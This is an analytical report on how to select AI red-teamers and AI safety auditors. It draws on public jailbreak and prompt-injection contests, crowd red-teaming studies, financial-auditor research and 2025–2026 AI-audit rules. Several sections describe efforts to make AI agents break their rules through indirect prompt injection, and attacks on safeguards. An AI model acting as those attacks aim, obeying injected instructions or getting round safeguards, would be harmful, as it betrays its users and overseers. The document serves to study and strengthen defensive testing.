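Real pairs will often find fewer than 8.4 flaws because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each tester has a 90% chance of finding each of five easy flaws and a 30% chance of finding each of five hard ones. Each tester still finds six on average, but two working separately find only 7.5 between them because they mostly find the same easy ones.

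The best team therefore need not consist of the best individuals:

| Tester | Flaws found (numbered 1 to 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7 |
| C | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 4 |

An employer who hires the two highest scorers gets A and B, who together find eight of the ten flaws, while A and C would find all ten. Even a test that perfectly predicted how many flaws each person would find would lead the employer to choose the wrong pair. The usual validity studies can't detect this problem because they score each person separately.

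Developers can also use the overlap between two testers' findings to help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. Similarly, a developer can multiply the two testers' totals and divide by the number of flaws they both found. If each found six and they shared four, the estimate is 36 / 4 = 9 flaws, of which the testers have found eight. The estimate tends to be too low when some flaws are easy for everyone to find. In the example with five easy flaws and five hard ones, two testers share 4.5 on average, which gives an estimate of eight flaws when there are ten.

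### Effort and skill in public contests

Public contests provide most of the data on who finds flaws in AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Participants tried to get AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, to break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of which succeeded.

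A few participants usually make most of the attempts and find most of the flaws. In a later Gray Swan contest with 464 participants, the top 50 accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the 8,648 successes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The top 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, and everyone else averaged roughly 80.

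Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, but persistence would explain the figures just as well. If the 50 people with the most successes also made the most attempts, they succeeded about once in 31 attempts, like everyone else. They may have chosen harder targets, which would hide some skill, but an employer can't judge skill from the totals.

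Other results from the contest are better evidence of unusual ability. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of these each came entirely from one participant. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Its creator submitted attacks that hundreds of others had not, which is what an employer wants from a red-teamer.

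Effort was similarly concentrated in one of the earliest large studies, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). About 50 of the 324 crowd workers made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks on the company's models. The researchers also estimated each worker's effectiveness from how harmful the models' replies were, and found that some workers were much more effective than others. This estimate is better evidence of skill than a count of attacks, because it doesn't reward people simply for trying more often.

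An AI model scored how harmful the replies were, so a worker's measured effectiveness depends partly on whose idea of harm that model learned. People who judged a sample of 1,000 attacks often disagreed about which had succeeded. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no question.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

HackerOne and Hack The Box, two cybersecurity companies, ran a ten-day contest with 11 tasks in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 98% of active players completed the introductory task but only 34% completed the final one. The 98% is high partly because players counted as active only if they had solved at least one task. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% completed the introductory task and 15% completed the final one.

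The median active player solved ten of the 11 tasks, so most of the tasks did little to separate good players from very good ones. The final task did, and the paper's counts show how well the other ten predicted success on it:

| Result on the other ten tasks | Tried the final task | Solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all ten | 123 | 72 (59%) |
| Missed at least one | 47 | 2 (4%) |

Among those who tried the final task, the correlation between the two results is 0.49. An employer could use easy tasks to screen out people unlikely to cope with hard ones, but would still need hard tasks to choose among the rest. The correlation probably overstates the role of skill, since people with more free time that week could do more of everything.

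### Automated and manual attempts

The ability to automate attacks may also distinguish successful red-teamers. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. People who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, and about 41% of the users never solved a challenge.

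The comparison doesn't show that automation caused the difference, because users chose their own methods. People who write a program to attack a challenge can code and have decided to keep trying. The classification added to this bias because the researchers initially labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who lost interest after a few tries counted against the manual approach. However, people had more reason to automate when a challenge was hard, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

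Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but people who combined manual and automated work on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. The first group may have turned to automation after failing by hand, in which case they were working on harder problems.

The result is a reason to check whether applicants can automate their work, but it doesn't show how much that ability should count in hiring. The data also end in March 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at writing code, so an applicant may no longer need to be a good programmer to automate a search.

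### The missing data on background

None of these analyses shows whether security professionals, AI researchers or complete beginners did best. Bozdemir and colleagues worked with anonymised records. In 2022, 115 of Anthropic's 324 crowd workers answered survey questions about their education, age and other characteristics, but the survey was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link the answers to anyone's results.

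This is a missed opportunity, because contests have thousands of participants and would need only a short questionnaire. But a comparison of contestants would have to allow for effort, since students who played all week would probably beat professionals who entered for an hour out of curiosity.

### What a contest score leaves out

Contest organisers tell participants what to achieve. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, for example, each scenario specified the harmful action the agent had to take. Red-teamers at a company often have to decide for themselves what to look for, and someone who is excellent at reaching a given target may be poor at thinking of one.

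Contest scores also tend to reward quantity. Gray Swan's prizes in spring 2025 went to people with the most successes, the fastest successes and the first success against a given target, and none of these prizes rewarded severity. Payment by volume has a similar effect. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowd workers reused one template with different words filled in, which produced many attacks with little thought.

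Success in a contest can also be a fluke, because language models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same models, many of the attacks failed. A developer needs to know how often a flaw appears before deciding how urgently to fix it.

The 2024 challenge at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, came closer to the real job. Participants had to show that a language model behaved worse than its published documentation claimed. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reports that they had to prove their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, and that judges evaluated every written report by hand.

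Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET research fellow, won the grand prize for the best single submission. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he says the judges made him extend his report because it had too few examples. He found that the model gave false legal information, and the developers changed its documentation as a result.

Shea-Blymyer thinks he won mainly because he understood the difference between a single failure and a flaw that makes a model unsuitable for a whole class of uses. He also credits his general knowledge of what language models can do and his sense of which failures could hurt people. A count of successes doesn't measure this last quality, which is a judgement of severity. But this is one winner's explanation of his own success, and people who lost may have had the same qualities.

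### Hiring from contests

Gray Swan hires from its own competitions. According to its *AI Red Teaming*, four full-time employees, nine contractors and an intern started in them. The company also says that contestants need no previous experience, and mentions bored students among them.

Hiring through contests is reasonable because a contest is a kind of work sample, and a track record was the best predictor of accuracy among forecasters. Contests also give people without credentials a chance to prove themselves. But Gray Swan makes the claim on a page that encourages people to enter its contests, and it doesn't compare these recruits with people hired in other ways. The 14 people are evidence that contests can lead to jobs, but we can't tell from them whether contest winners make better red-teamers than other applicants would.

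An employer who recruits from a leaderboard should at least divide each person's successes by their number of attempts and look at which targets they chose. The employer should also read something each person has written, because a flaw is of little use to a developer whose engineers can't reproduce it from the report.

### How developers choose external testers

Developers often choose outside testers by experience or expertise. For the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its safeguards. It asked applicants whether they were new to this work, did it part-time or as a hobby, or were full-time bug-bounty hunters, who are paid for the flaws they report. Most of those invited had attacked language models before. Experience seems a sensible first filter, but choosing experienced testers doesn't show that they found more flaws than newcomers.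 Ganguli and colleagues note that OpenAI tested DALL·E 2, an image generator, with a team of experts chosen for their fields.

The UK AI Security Institute sponsored Gray Swan's open contest in spring 2025 and coordinated the judging with its American counterpart. AI systems made the first decision on each submission, and experts from the institutes reviewed difficult appeals. An open contest removes the need to predict who will do well, but it suits only systems that developers are willing to expose to strangers.

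#### Domain experts and security specialists

The argument for domain experts is strongest when judging a finding takes specialist knowledge. In 2022, some of Anthropic's crowd workers asked the models about weapons or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Experts can also think of failures that other people wouldn't. None of the crowd workers' attacks tested whether the models would write harmful computer code, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that with more domain experts, someone might have tried it.

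Red-teamers don't always need expertise in a subject to find a flaw. Shea-Blymyer won with a finding about legal advice and mentions no legal training, although he argues that developers need lawyers to design such tests and evaluate the results. An employer could therefore use generalists to search widely and experts to assess the findings. Experts could also search in fields where the failures are subtle.

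Security specialists have a different kind of knowledge. CSET distinguishes between testing a model through text prompts and attacking the model and the software around it. The two require different expertise and test environments, and neither can replace the other. Someone who is very good at getting a chatbot to misbehave may not know how to break into the server it runs on. An employer should decide which job it is filling before designing a test for candidates.

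Background also influences what testers look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts. The interviewees' disciplines shaped whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. A team from one discipline may therefore share blind spots that adding another person from that discipline would do little to remove.

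#### People from affected groups

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, found no significant difference between members of a group and other people in how often they got a model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about that group. It tested whether members would be better at this because they may know the stereotypes better. The study's 225 red-teamers had 8,360 conversations with a model. When the task targeted a particular group, members of that group made half of the attacks and other people made the rest.

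Group membership did matter for judging the results. According to the paper's text, people from the targeted group said the model had broken the rules in 45% of conversations, compared with 30% for other people, but the paper's table gives the second figure as 39%. Even 39% looks too low, because in the same table outsiders found violations in 41% of both the hate speech and the stereotype conversations, which average to 41%. The real gap is therefore probably nearer 5 percentage points than 15. It was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

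These results support including members of affected groups among the people who judge attacks, on questions where raters' backgrounds legitimately matter. They give no reason to expect members of a group to succeed more often as attackers. But Weidinger and colleagues compared success rates, and two groups can succeed equally often while finding different flaws. If members of a group find problems that outsiders miss, they are valuable to the team even with an average success rate.

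*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports a session with 20 people from stereotyped groups. Each worked for about 45 minutes, and together they made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded. That success rate is high, but other people might have done as well on the same task, so it doesn't show whether the participants' background helped. They also found the work demanding and at times frustrating, so an employer that recruits people for their experience of prejudice should consider how the work affects them.

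Employers can reduce overlap through instructions as well as hiring. Weidinger and colleagues gave each red-teamer a randomly generated assignment that named the rule to test and, where relevant, the group to target. This spread the attacks fairly evenly across most groups, whereas people who choose for themselves tend to look for familiar or easy flaws. If two excellent testers keep finding the same flaws, giving them different assignments may be cheaper than replacing one.

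### Aptitude tests and trials

There appears to be no published validity study of AI red-teamers, so nobody can say how well intelligence, personality, coding skill or security experience predicts success in this job.

Aptitude tests from conventional cyber security may help to select red-teamers, but there seems to be no published figure for how well any of them predicts results in AI red-teaming. Armed forces have developed such tests to help choose recruits for cyber training, and the tests are usually judged by how well they predict performance on the course. That is useful to an employer who plans to train beginners, but it is weaker evidence about who will find flaws that others miss, since everyone on a course can pass by learning the same material. Such a test is more likely to help in choosing people to attack the software around a model than in choosing people to mislead the model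 in conversation.

Until somebody does that research, a trial is probably the best way to choose red-teamers. The employer could give every candidate the same number of hours with an older system whose flaws it knows but has not published. Equal hours remove much of the advantage of having free time. Candidates would choose their own targets and write a report on their most important finding. Judges who don't know the candidates' names would then rate the flaw's severity and try to reproduce it from the report.

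Ten known flaws are too few for a precise score, so a difference of one or two between candidates means little. Testing candidates on a second system would give more information and show whether their unusual finds were luck.

The employer can then choose people in order of what they add. In the earlier example, it would hire A first and then C, because C adds three flaws to A's list and B adds only one. The trial should also credit candidates for flaws that aren't on the list of known ones, since finding a flaw the developer had never noticed is the most useful result a red-teamer can produce.

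## Auditors: evidence from finance and the rules for AI auditors

Outsiders have audited too few AI companies for anyone to measure which people do it well. Financial auditors are the most similar large group. They examine a company that would prefer a favourable report, and they depend on that company for most of their evidence. Researchers in Sweden have compared financial auditors' scores on military tests they took when young with the quality of their work many years later.

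### Warnings that a client may fail

If a financial auditor seriously doubts that a client can stay in business over roughly the next year, the audit report should include a going-concern warning. This is one of the few audit judgements that researchers can check against events, because the company later fails or survives.

An auditor can make a mistake by failing to warn about a company that then fails, or by warning about one that survives. Researchers have to count these two mistakes separately, as they do for people who check AI output, because few companies fail and an auditor who never warned would nearly always be right.

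Going-concern warnings are an imperfect test of auditors' judgement. A warning can cause a struggling company to fail, because lenders may withdraw their money when they read it. A company can also survive by luck after a reasonable warning.

### IQ and audit quality in Sweden

*IQ and audit quality* (Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more intelligent audit partners do better audits. The partner leads the audit team and is responsible for its conclusion. Aalto University's *Auditing is about teamwork* reports that the data covered 407 lead auditors and the annual accounts they approved for listed and unlisted companies between 2000 and 2009. The IQ scores came from tests the Swedish army gave these auditors before their military service.

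The study is stronger because the auditors took the test before starting their auditing careers, so success at work couldn't have raised their scores. They also weren't applying for an auditing job, so they had no reason to prepare for the test as applicants might.

Audit partners with higher IQ scores gave more accurate going-concern warnings. According to Aalto University, they avoided needless pessimism but still warned lenders when a client's future was in doubt. Both results matter because even an unskilled partner could avoid false alarms by warning less often.

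Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's summary gives the size of the improvement, so readers can't compare it directly with the correlations from hiring research. With ten years of accounts from 407 auditors, even a small effect could be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that an employer would gain much by choosing the partner with the higher score.

#### Accruals and fees

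Kallunki and colleagues also looked at the clients' accounts. A company's profit includes sales that customers haven't paid for yet and costs that the company hasn't paid yet. These items, called accruals, involve estimates, so managers can inflate profit by assuming, for example, that nearly every customer will pay. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals would normally be and treat the remainder as abnormal. If abnormal accruals raise profit a lot, the auditor may have accepted overly optimistic figures.

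Clients of higher-IQ partners had somewhat lower abnormal accruals of this kind, but Kallunki and colleagues call the evidence weak. The measure is also noisy, since a company that has just won a big contract may have unusual accruals for honest reasons. The result is therefore little evidence either way about whether ability matters in this part of an audit.

Clients also paid more for audits led by higher-IQ partners. Clients may have recognised better work, or these partners may have spent longer on each audit. But clients may also pay for a partner's business advice or reputation, so a high fee is weaker evidence of good judgement than an accurate warning.

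#### What else could explain the result

Partners were not assigned to clients at random, so audit firms may give their ablest partners the most important clients, which may also keep better records and have more competent managers. *Yes, an Auditor's IQ Score Really Matters* (Kallunki, Niemi and Nilsson, 2015) describes a related analysis of whether smarter auditors have more important clients. The analysis controlled for other factors known to affect fees, but such controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

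Audits are also done by teams, so a clever partner may read the evidence better or may attract better junior staff. The difference might not matter to an audit firm that wants good audits, but it would matter to an employer hiring somebody to work alone.

The partners had already come through university, professional exams and years of promotion. Lasse Niemi, one of the researchers, describes them as a smart group of people. This is range restriction, a familiar problem in hiring research, so IQ might matter more among ordinary applicants than among partners. When these auditors took the test, military service was compulsory only for men, so the study also provides little evidence about women.

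Even a real average effect wouldn't let an employer rank individual partners by their warnings. If a partner signs 50 reports a year and 2% of the clients fail, there will be ten failures in ten years. If the partner has a 60% chance of warning before each one, luck alone will typically move the share of failures with a warning by about 15 percentage points. An employer comparing two candidates can't average out this luck the way researchers can over hundreds of partners.

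### Leadership ability

The Swedish military also assessed leadership ability at around age 18. Dong, Kallunki and colleagues (2024), in *Leadership ability*, used these scores to study qualified auditors' careers. Higher scores strongly predicted higher income and career success, although the rewards came much later than in the general labour market. Firms whose auditors scored higher also had larger client portfolios and were more profitable.

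Dong and colleagues found strong evidence that leadership ability improved auditors' commercial performance, but only "some evidence" that it went with better audits. Good leaders may be good at winning clients and keeping them happy, which is partly a different skill from finding problems in their accounts.

An employer who recruits AI auditors by seniority is therefore likely to get people with leadership ability and commercial success, but can be less sure of getting good judgement. Leadership could still be useful in an AI audit, where the lead auditor may have to coordinate security specialists with people who test models. An employer who wants leadership for that reason should assess it separately from the ability to find problems.

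Nearly a quarter of the auditors left the profession during the period studied. Those who left had about the same leadership ability as those who stayed.

### Knowledge, experience and scepticism

Experiments give researchers more control than archival data, because every auditor can work on the same case. In one of the best-known experiments, reported in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (1990), Sarah Bonner and Barry Lewis gave auditors tasks that required different kinds of knowledge. They also measured each person's knowledge of the subject and general problem-solving ability. More experienced auditors did better on average, but specific knowledge and problem-solving ability explained the differences between individuals better than years of experience did.

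This makes sense because auditors' careers vary so much. Someone who has spent ten years auditing shops may know a lot about inventory and nothing about complicated financial contracts. As with clinicians and exam markers, years of experience build expertise only if the person has dealt with the relevant problem and found out how well they handled it.

The same distinction applies to financial auditors who move into AI. They know how to sample records and check whether a company follows its own procedures, which would help them notice that a developer had skipped a required review. Those skills wouldn't help them judge whether a test of a model's ability to write malicious software had shown the full extent of that ability. An AI researcher may have the opposite problem and accept a developer's summary of its records without asking to see the originals.

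Auditors are also supposed to be sceptical, and some psychologists and accountants treat scepticism as a stable trait. In 2010 Kathy Hurtt published the most widely used questionnaire for measuring it. Its 30 statements measure six characteristics: a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgement, the search for knowledge, an understanding of people's motives, self-esteem and autonomy. The last two are there because an auditor who notices a problem has to trust their judgement enough to act on it.

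Hurtt's scale treats a sceptic as someone who keeps an open mind until they have seen the evidence. Others think an auditor should start by suspecting that something is wrong. Luc Quadackers, Tom Groot and Arnold Wright compared the two views in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2014), a study of auditors in the Netherlands. A general distrust of other people predicted sceptical judgements better than Hurtt's scale did, especially when the client was riskier.

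In studies like this one, people score well for more sceptical judgements, whether or not the case justifies them, so the results don't show that distrustful people are better auditors. The emissions experiment on people who check AI output favoured suspicious people in a similar way.

Applicants can fake their answers to a scepticism questionnaire as easily as to a survey of attitudes to AI. An employer who wants sceptical auditors could instead give applicants a file containing a plausible but false explanation and see whether they question it.

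### Finding a problem and reporting it

An auditor who notices a problem may still leave it out of the report. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounting and reports it. In other words,

chance that a problem reaches the report = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found.

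Suppose auditor A finds 90% of serious problems but reports only half of them because she fears losing the client. Auditor B finds 60% and reports 95% of them. A then reports 45% of all serious problems, and B reports 57%. Even if A found every problem, she would report only 50%, so greater ability would not make her the better choice unless her incentives also changed.

The formula also shows that ability matters less when incentives are bad. If an auditor reports only half of the problems they find, finding ten more adds five to the report.

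Financial pressure is the most obvious reason for auditors to stay silent. The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, then decides whether to rehire it the next year. AI auditing could make this worse because there are few large developers. An audit firm with five of them as clients might lose a fifth of its income if one left. An auditor may also hope to work for the developer, or may have helped to design the safeguards under review.

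Auditors can stay silent in milder ways than hiding a discovery. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, does the tests and issues a favourable report. Each statement in the report may be true, but a customer could easily take it as approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but her example is realistic.

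The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported that pollution was just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

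Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The reform didn't require auditors to be more intelligent or better qualified. But it changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Measuring chimney smoke is also simpler than judging an AI company's safety, where a lack of skill may cause more of the failures.

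In the Swedish results, going-concern accuracy depends on both finding a problem and reporting it, so it can't show which one explains the link with IQ. A partner with a high IQ may have understood the client's finances better, or may have been more willing to deliver bad news because finding other clients would be easy.

### What the rules require of AI auditors

Between July 2025 and September 2026, standards bodies, two American states and the White House addressed who should audit AI companies. Some of their documents cover audits of a company's procedures, and others cover audits of its safeguards against catastrophe. An auditor who is competent at one kind may not be competent at the other.

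#### ISO/IEC 42006

Companies can get a certificate showing that their AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks they use to govern their work on AI, meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates. The certificate is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

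The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has separate clauses on conflicts of interest, technical competence and how certifiers show what their auditors know. BSI, Britain's national standards body, notes in its description, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), that certifying AI management systems is a new market, which is a reason to write competence criteria for it.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers in general. Under the older standard, a competent evaluator has to watch a new auditor carry out an audit, and the certifier has to evaluate its auditors on site from time to time afterwards. This is close to a work sample test, but it has no answer key, so an auditor who overlooks a problem will pass if the observer overlooks it too.

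#### California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. The first creates a voluntary status for auditors, and the second a compulsory register.

Under the first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization". The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether applicants employ people with "sufficient technical expertise", whether they can assess risks and choose suitable methods, and how they manage conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may charge a developer normal market rates, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

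Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given them a strong reason to do so, because certification would have helped protect them in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The enacted law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in such lawsuits. This probably reduces business for good auditors, but it also removes a reason for developers to look for the most lenient certifier.

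The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but their employers may prefer criteria that lenient auditors can meet.

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. From January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out such an audit without registering. Auditors must list any relevant certifications and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The state will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

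AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills "collectively", which is sensible because few people know both AI and auditing well, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the team has them.

The rules on independence are much more specific. Auditors may not have a relationship with the client that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not assess systems they helped build. A firm can't assign someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

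AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a developer while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law lets them apply the day after the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer still has a reason to avoid annoying it.

Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants and accounting firms are deemed to meet the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, so the exemption doesn't let them take on AI audits they aren't competent to do. But it relies on a licence based on accounting knowledge to control who audits AI.

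#### Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits of the largest developers. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 for companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual audit of whether a developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. These rules include following the safety framework the developer wrote itself. An auditor could therefore find that a developer complied fully with a weak framework.

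The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. This is an odd way to define competence, because it depends on whether a firm has hired experts before, not on how good the experts are or whether they were right. A firm that had employed mediocre specialists would seem to qualify more easily than a new firm founded by excellent ones.

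The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, a phrase from financial auditing. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. This is a slight exaggeration, because organisations such as METR already do some of this work, but they have no agreed qualification or long record to help a developer choose between them.

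The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and may choose a different one next year, so the auditor has a reason to protect future income by reporting favourably.

Illinois gives auditors a right to all the material they reasonably need, which helps them find problems. The developer may require them to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. Those limits protect secrets but make it harder to check a complicated calculation or get a second opinion.

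#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to several layers of internal and external checks. One is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the companies' controls and monitoring work as intended. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document.

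Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Desai points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the commitment with a thorough investigation, and another with a brief review by a firm that depends on that company for business.

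She still described these gaps as open in her article of 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. They could recommend requirements for auditors, but nothing in Crowell & Moring's description of the announcement commits them to do so.

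### How the rules compare with the evidence

| Rule | Credentials or experience | Tested skill | Observed audits | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifier must demonstrate auditors' knowledge and experience | Certifier evaluates competence; an exam is one option | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Applicant must show its qualifications; criteria due by 2028 | Not in the law, but the agency could add it | Not in the law, but the agency could add it | Yes |
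| California AB 1405 | Auditor must list any certifications; separate route for licensed accountants | No | No | Yes, in detail |
| Illinois SB 315 | Firm must have experience of hiring AI safety experts | No test specified | No | Yes, but the developer chooses the auditor |
| White House accord | No | No | No | The word only |

None of the American documents sets a minimum number of years of experience. That agrees with the research on financial auditors, and it does not exclude people who have worked on AI safety for only a few years, as most in the field have.

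The state laws cover independence in much more detail than skill. This makes sense because officials can check financial relationships more easily than judgement, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that incentives matter a great deal. But none of the rules has a state agency assign or pay the auditor, or requires a second auditor to repeat part of the work, which were the experiment's main changes.

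The state laws also regulate organisations more than individuals. Niemi says recent research has found larger differences in quality between individual auditors than between audit firms. A reputable firm can therefore send a weak lead auditor, and approving the firm won't prevent that. ISO's observed audits are the only requirement in the table meant to check how well a particular person works.

The biggest omission is a test of skill. California's agency could still include one in the criteria it has to write by 2028. It could give each applicant's team the same fictional safety report, with supporting records and planted errors of varying importance. For example, the report might rely on a test that was too easy to show whether a model had a dangerous ability, and contain a harmless arithmetic mistake. Assessors would give the most credit for finding the serious error and explaining why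 it undermines the conclusion.

Such a test would measure whether auditors can find problems but not whether they would report them, because criticising a fictional company carries no risk of losing a client. To check reporting, the agency could have a second team repeat part of a few real audits, chosen at random after the first team has finished. Auditors who knew this might happen would have less reason to leave out problems they had found.

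Researchers may eventually be able to study individual AI auditors in Illinois as the Swedish researchers studied accountants. Each audit report there must list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, so researchers could link a person's background to the quality of their audits if developers don't redact the names. But the sample will be small for a long time. If ten developers qualify and each has one audit a year, Illinois will have 100 reports after a decade. The Swedish study had 407 lead auditors, each of whom could have signed many reports.

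## What selection gains compared with training and more raters

An employer that wants better judgements can hire more selectively, train the people it hires, or have several people judge each item and combine their answers. Each option costs money, and some arithmetic shows roughly how much each one improves the judgements.

### From validity to gain

When an employer hires the applicants with the highest test scores,

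average gain = validity × average test score of the people hired.

The gain is how much better these people judge than people hired at random would. Gains and scores are both in standard deviations, with the average applicant at 0. Multiplying by the validity corrects for high scorers being partly lucky and partly good at things the job doesn't require.

If scores follow the bell curve, the top 10% of applicants average 1.755, the top 20% average 1.40 and the top half average 0.80. With the revised validities from hiring research, the gains are:

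| Predictor | Validity | Hire the top 10% | Hire the top 20% | Hire the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive ability test (studies from this century) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that raters' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. Hiring the top 10% on a work sample would raise average accuracy to about 84%. If the employer had to hire half the applicants, the average would be less than 82%. Hiring the most experienced 10% instead would give an average of less than 81%.

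Recruiting more applicants has diminishing returns. If ten times as many people applied and the employer could hire the top 1% instead of the top 10%, the gain from a work sample would rise only from 0.58 to 0.88. The formula assumes that everyone accepts the job. If half refuse, the employer has to go twice as far down the list and the gain falls from 0.58 to 0.46, or lower if the best applicants are the most likely to refuse.

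### Several raters per item

If several people rate each item and the employer averages their ratings, the average is more reliable than a single rating. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

*R* is the reliability with which one rater's ratings separate the items.

| Raters per item | *R* = 0.40 | *R* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
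| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Two raters with a reliability of 0.50 each are together as reliable as three with 0.40 each. The same ratio holds for panels of any size, so an employer could pay the better raters up to 50% more per rating without spending more overall.

Selection could plausibly produce a difference of that size. Raising reliability from 0.40 to 0.50 requires cutting raters' typical error by 18%. Nobody seems to have measured how much this error varies between AI raters. If its standard deviation is 30% of the average error, a gain of 0.58 standard deviations would cut the error by 17% and raise reliability to 0.49. Hiring half the applicants would raise it only to 0.44.

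The first few extra raters improve accuracy the most. Jack Soll, who studies judgement at Duke University, asks his classes to guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the university's Fuqua School of Business, one person's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two people's guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Soll says that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50.

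For yes-or-no judgements, the employer can take a majority vote instead of an average. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three raters get 90% of items right and five get 94%. Both are much bigger improvements than hiring the top tenth and using one rater per item, which gets 84% right, but they cost three and five times as much per item.

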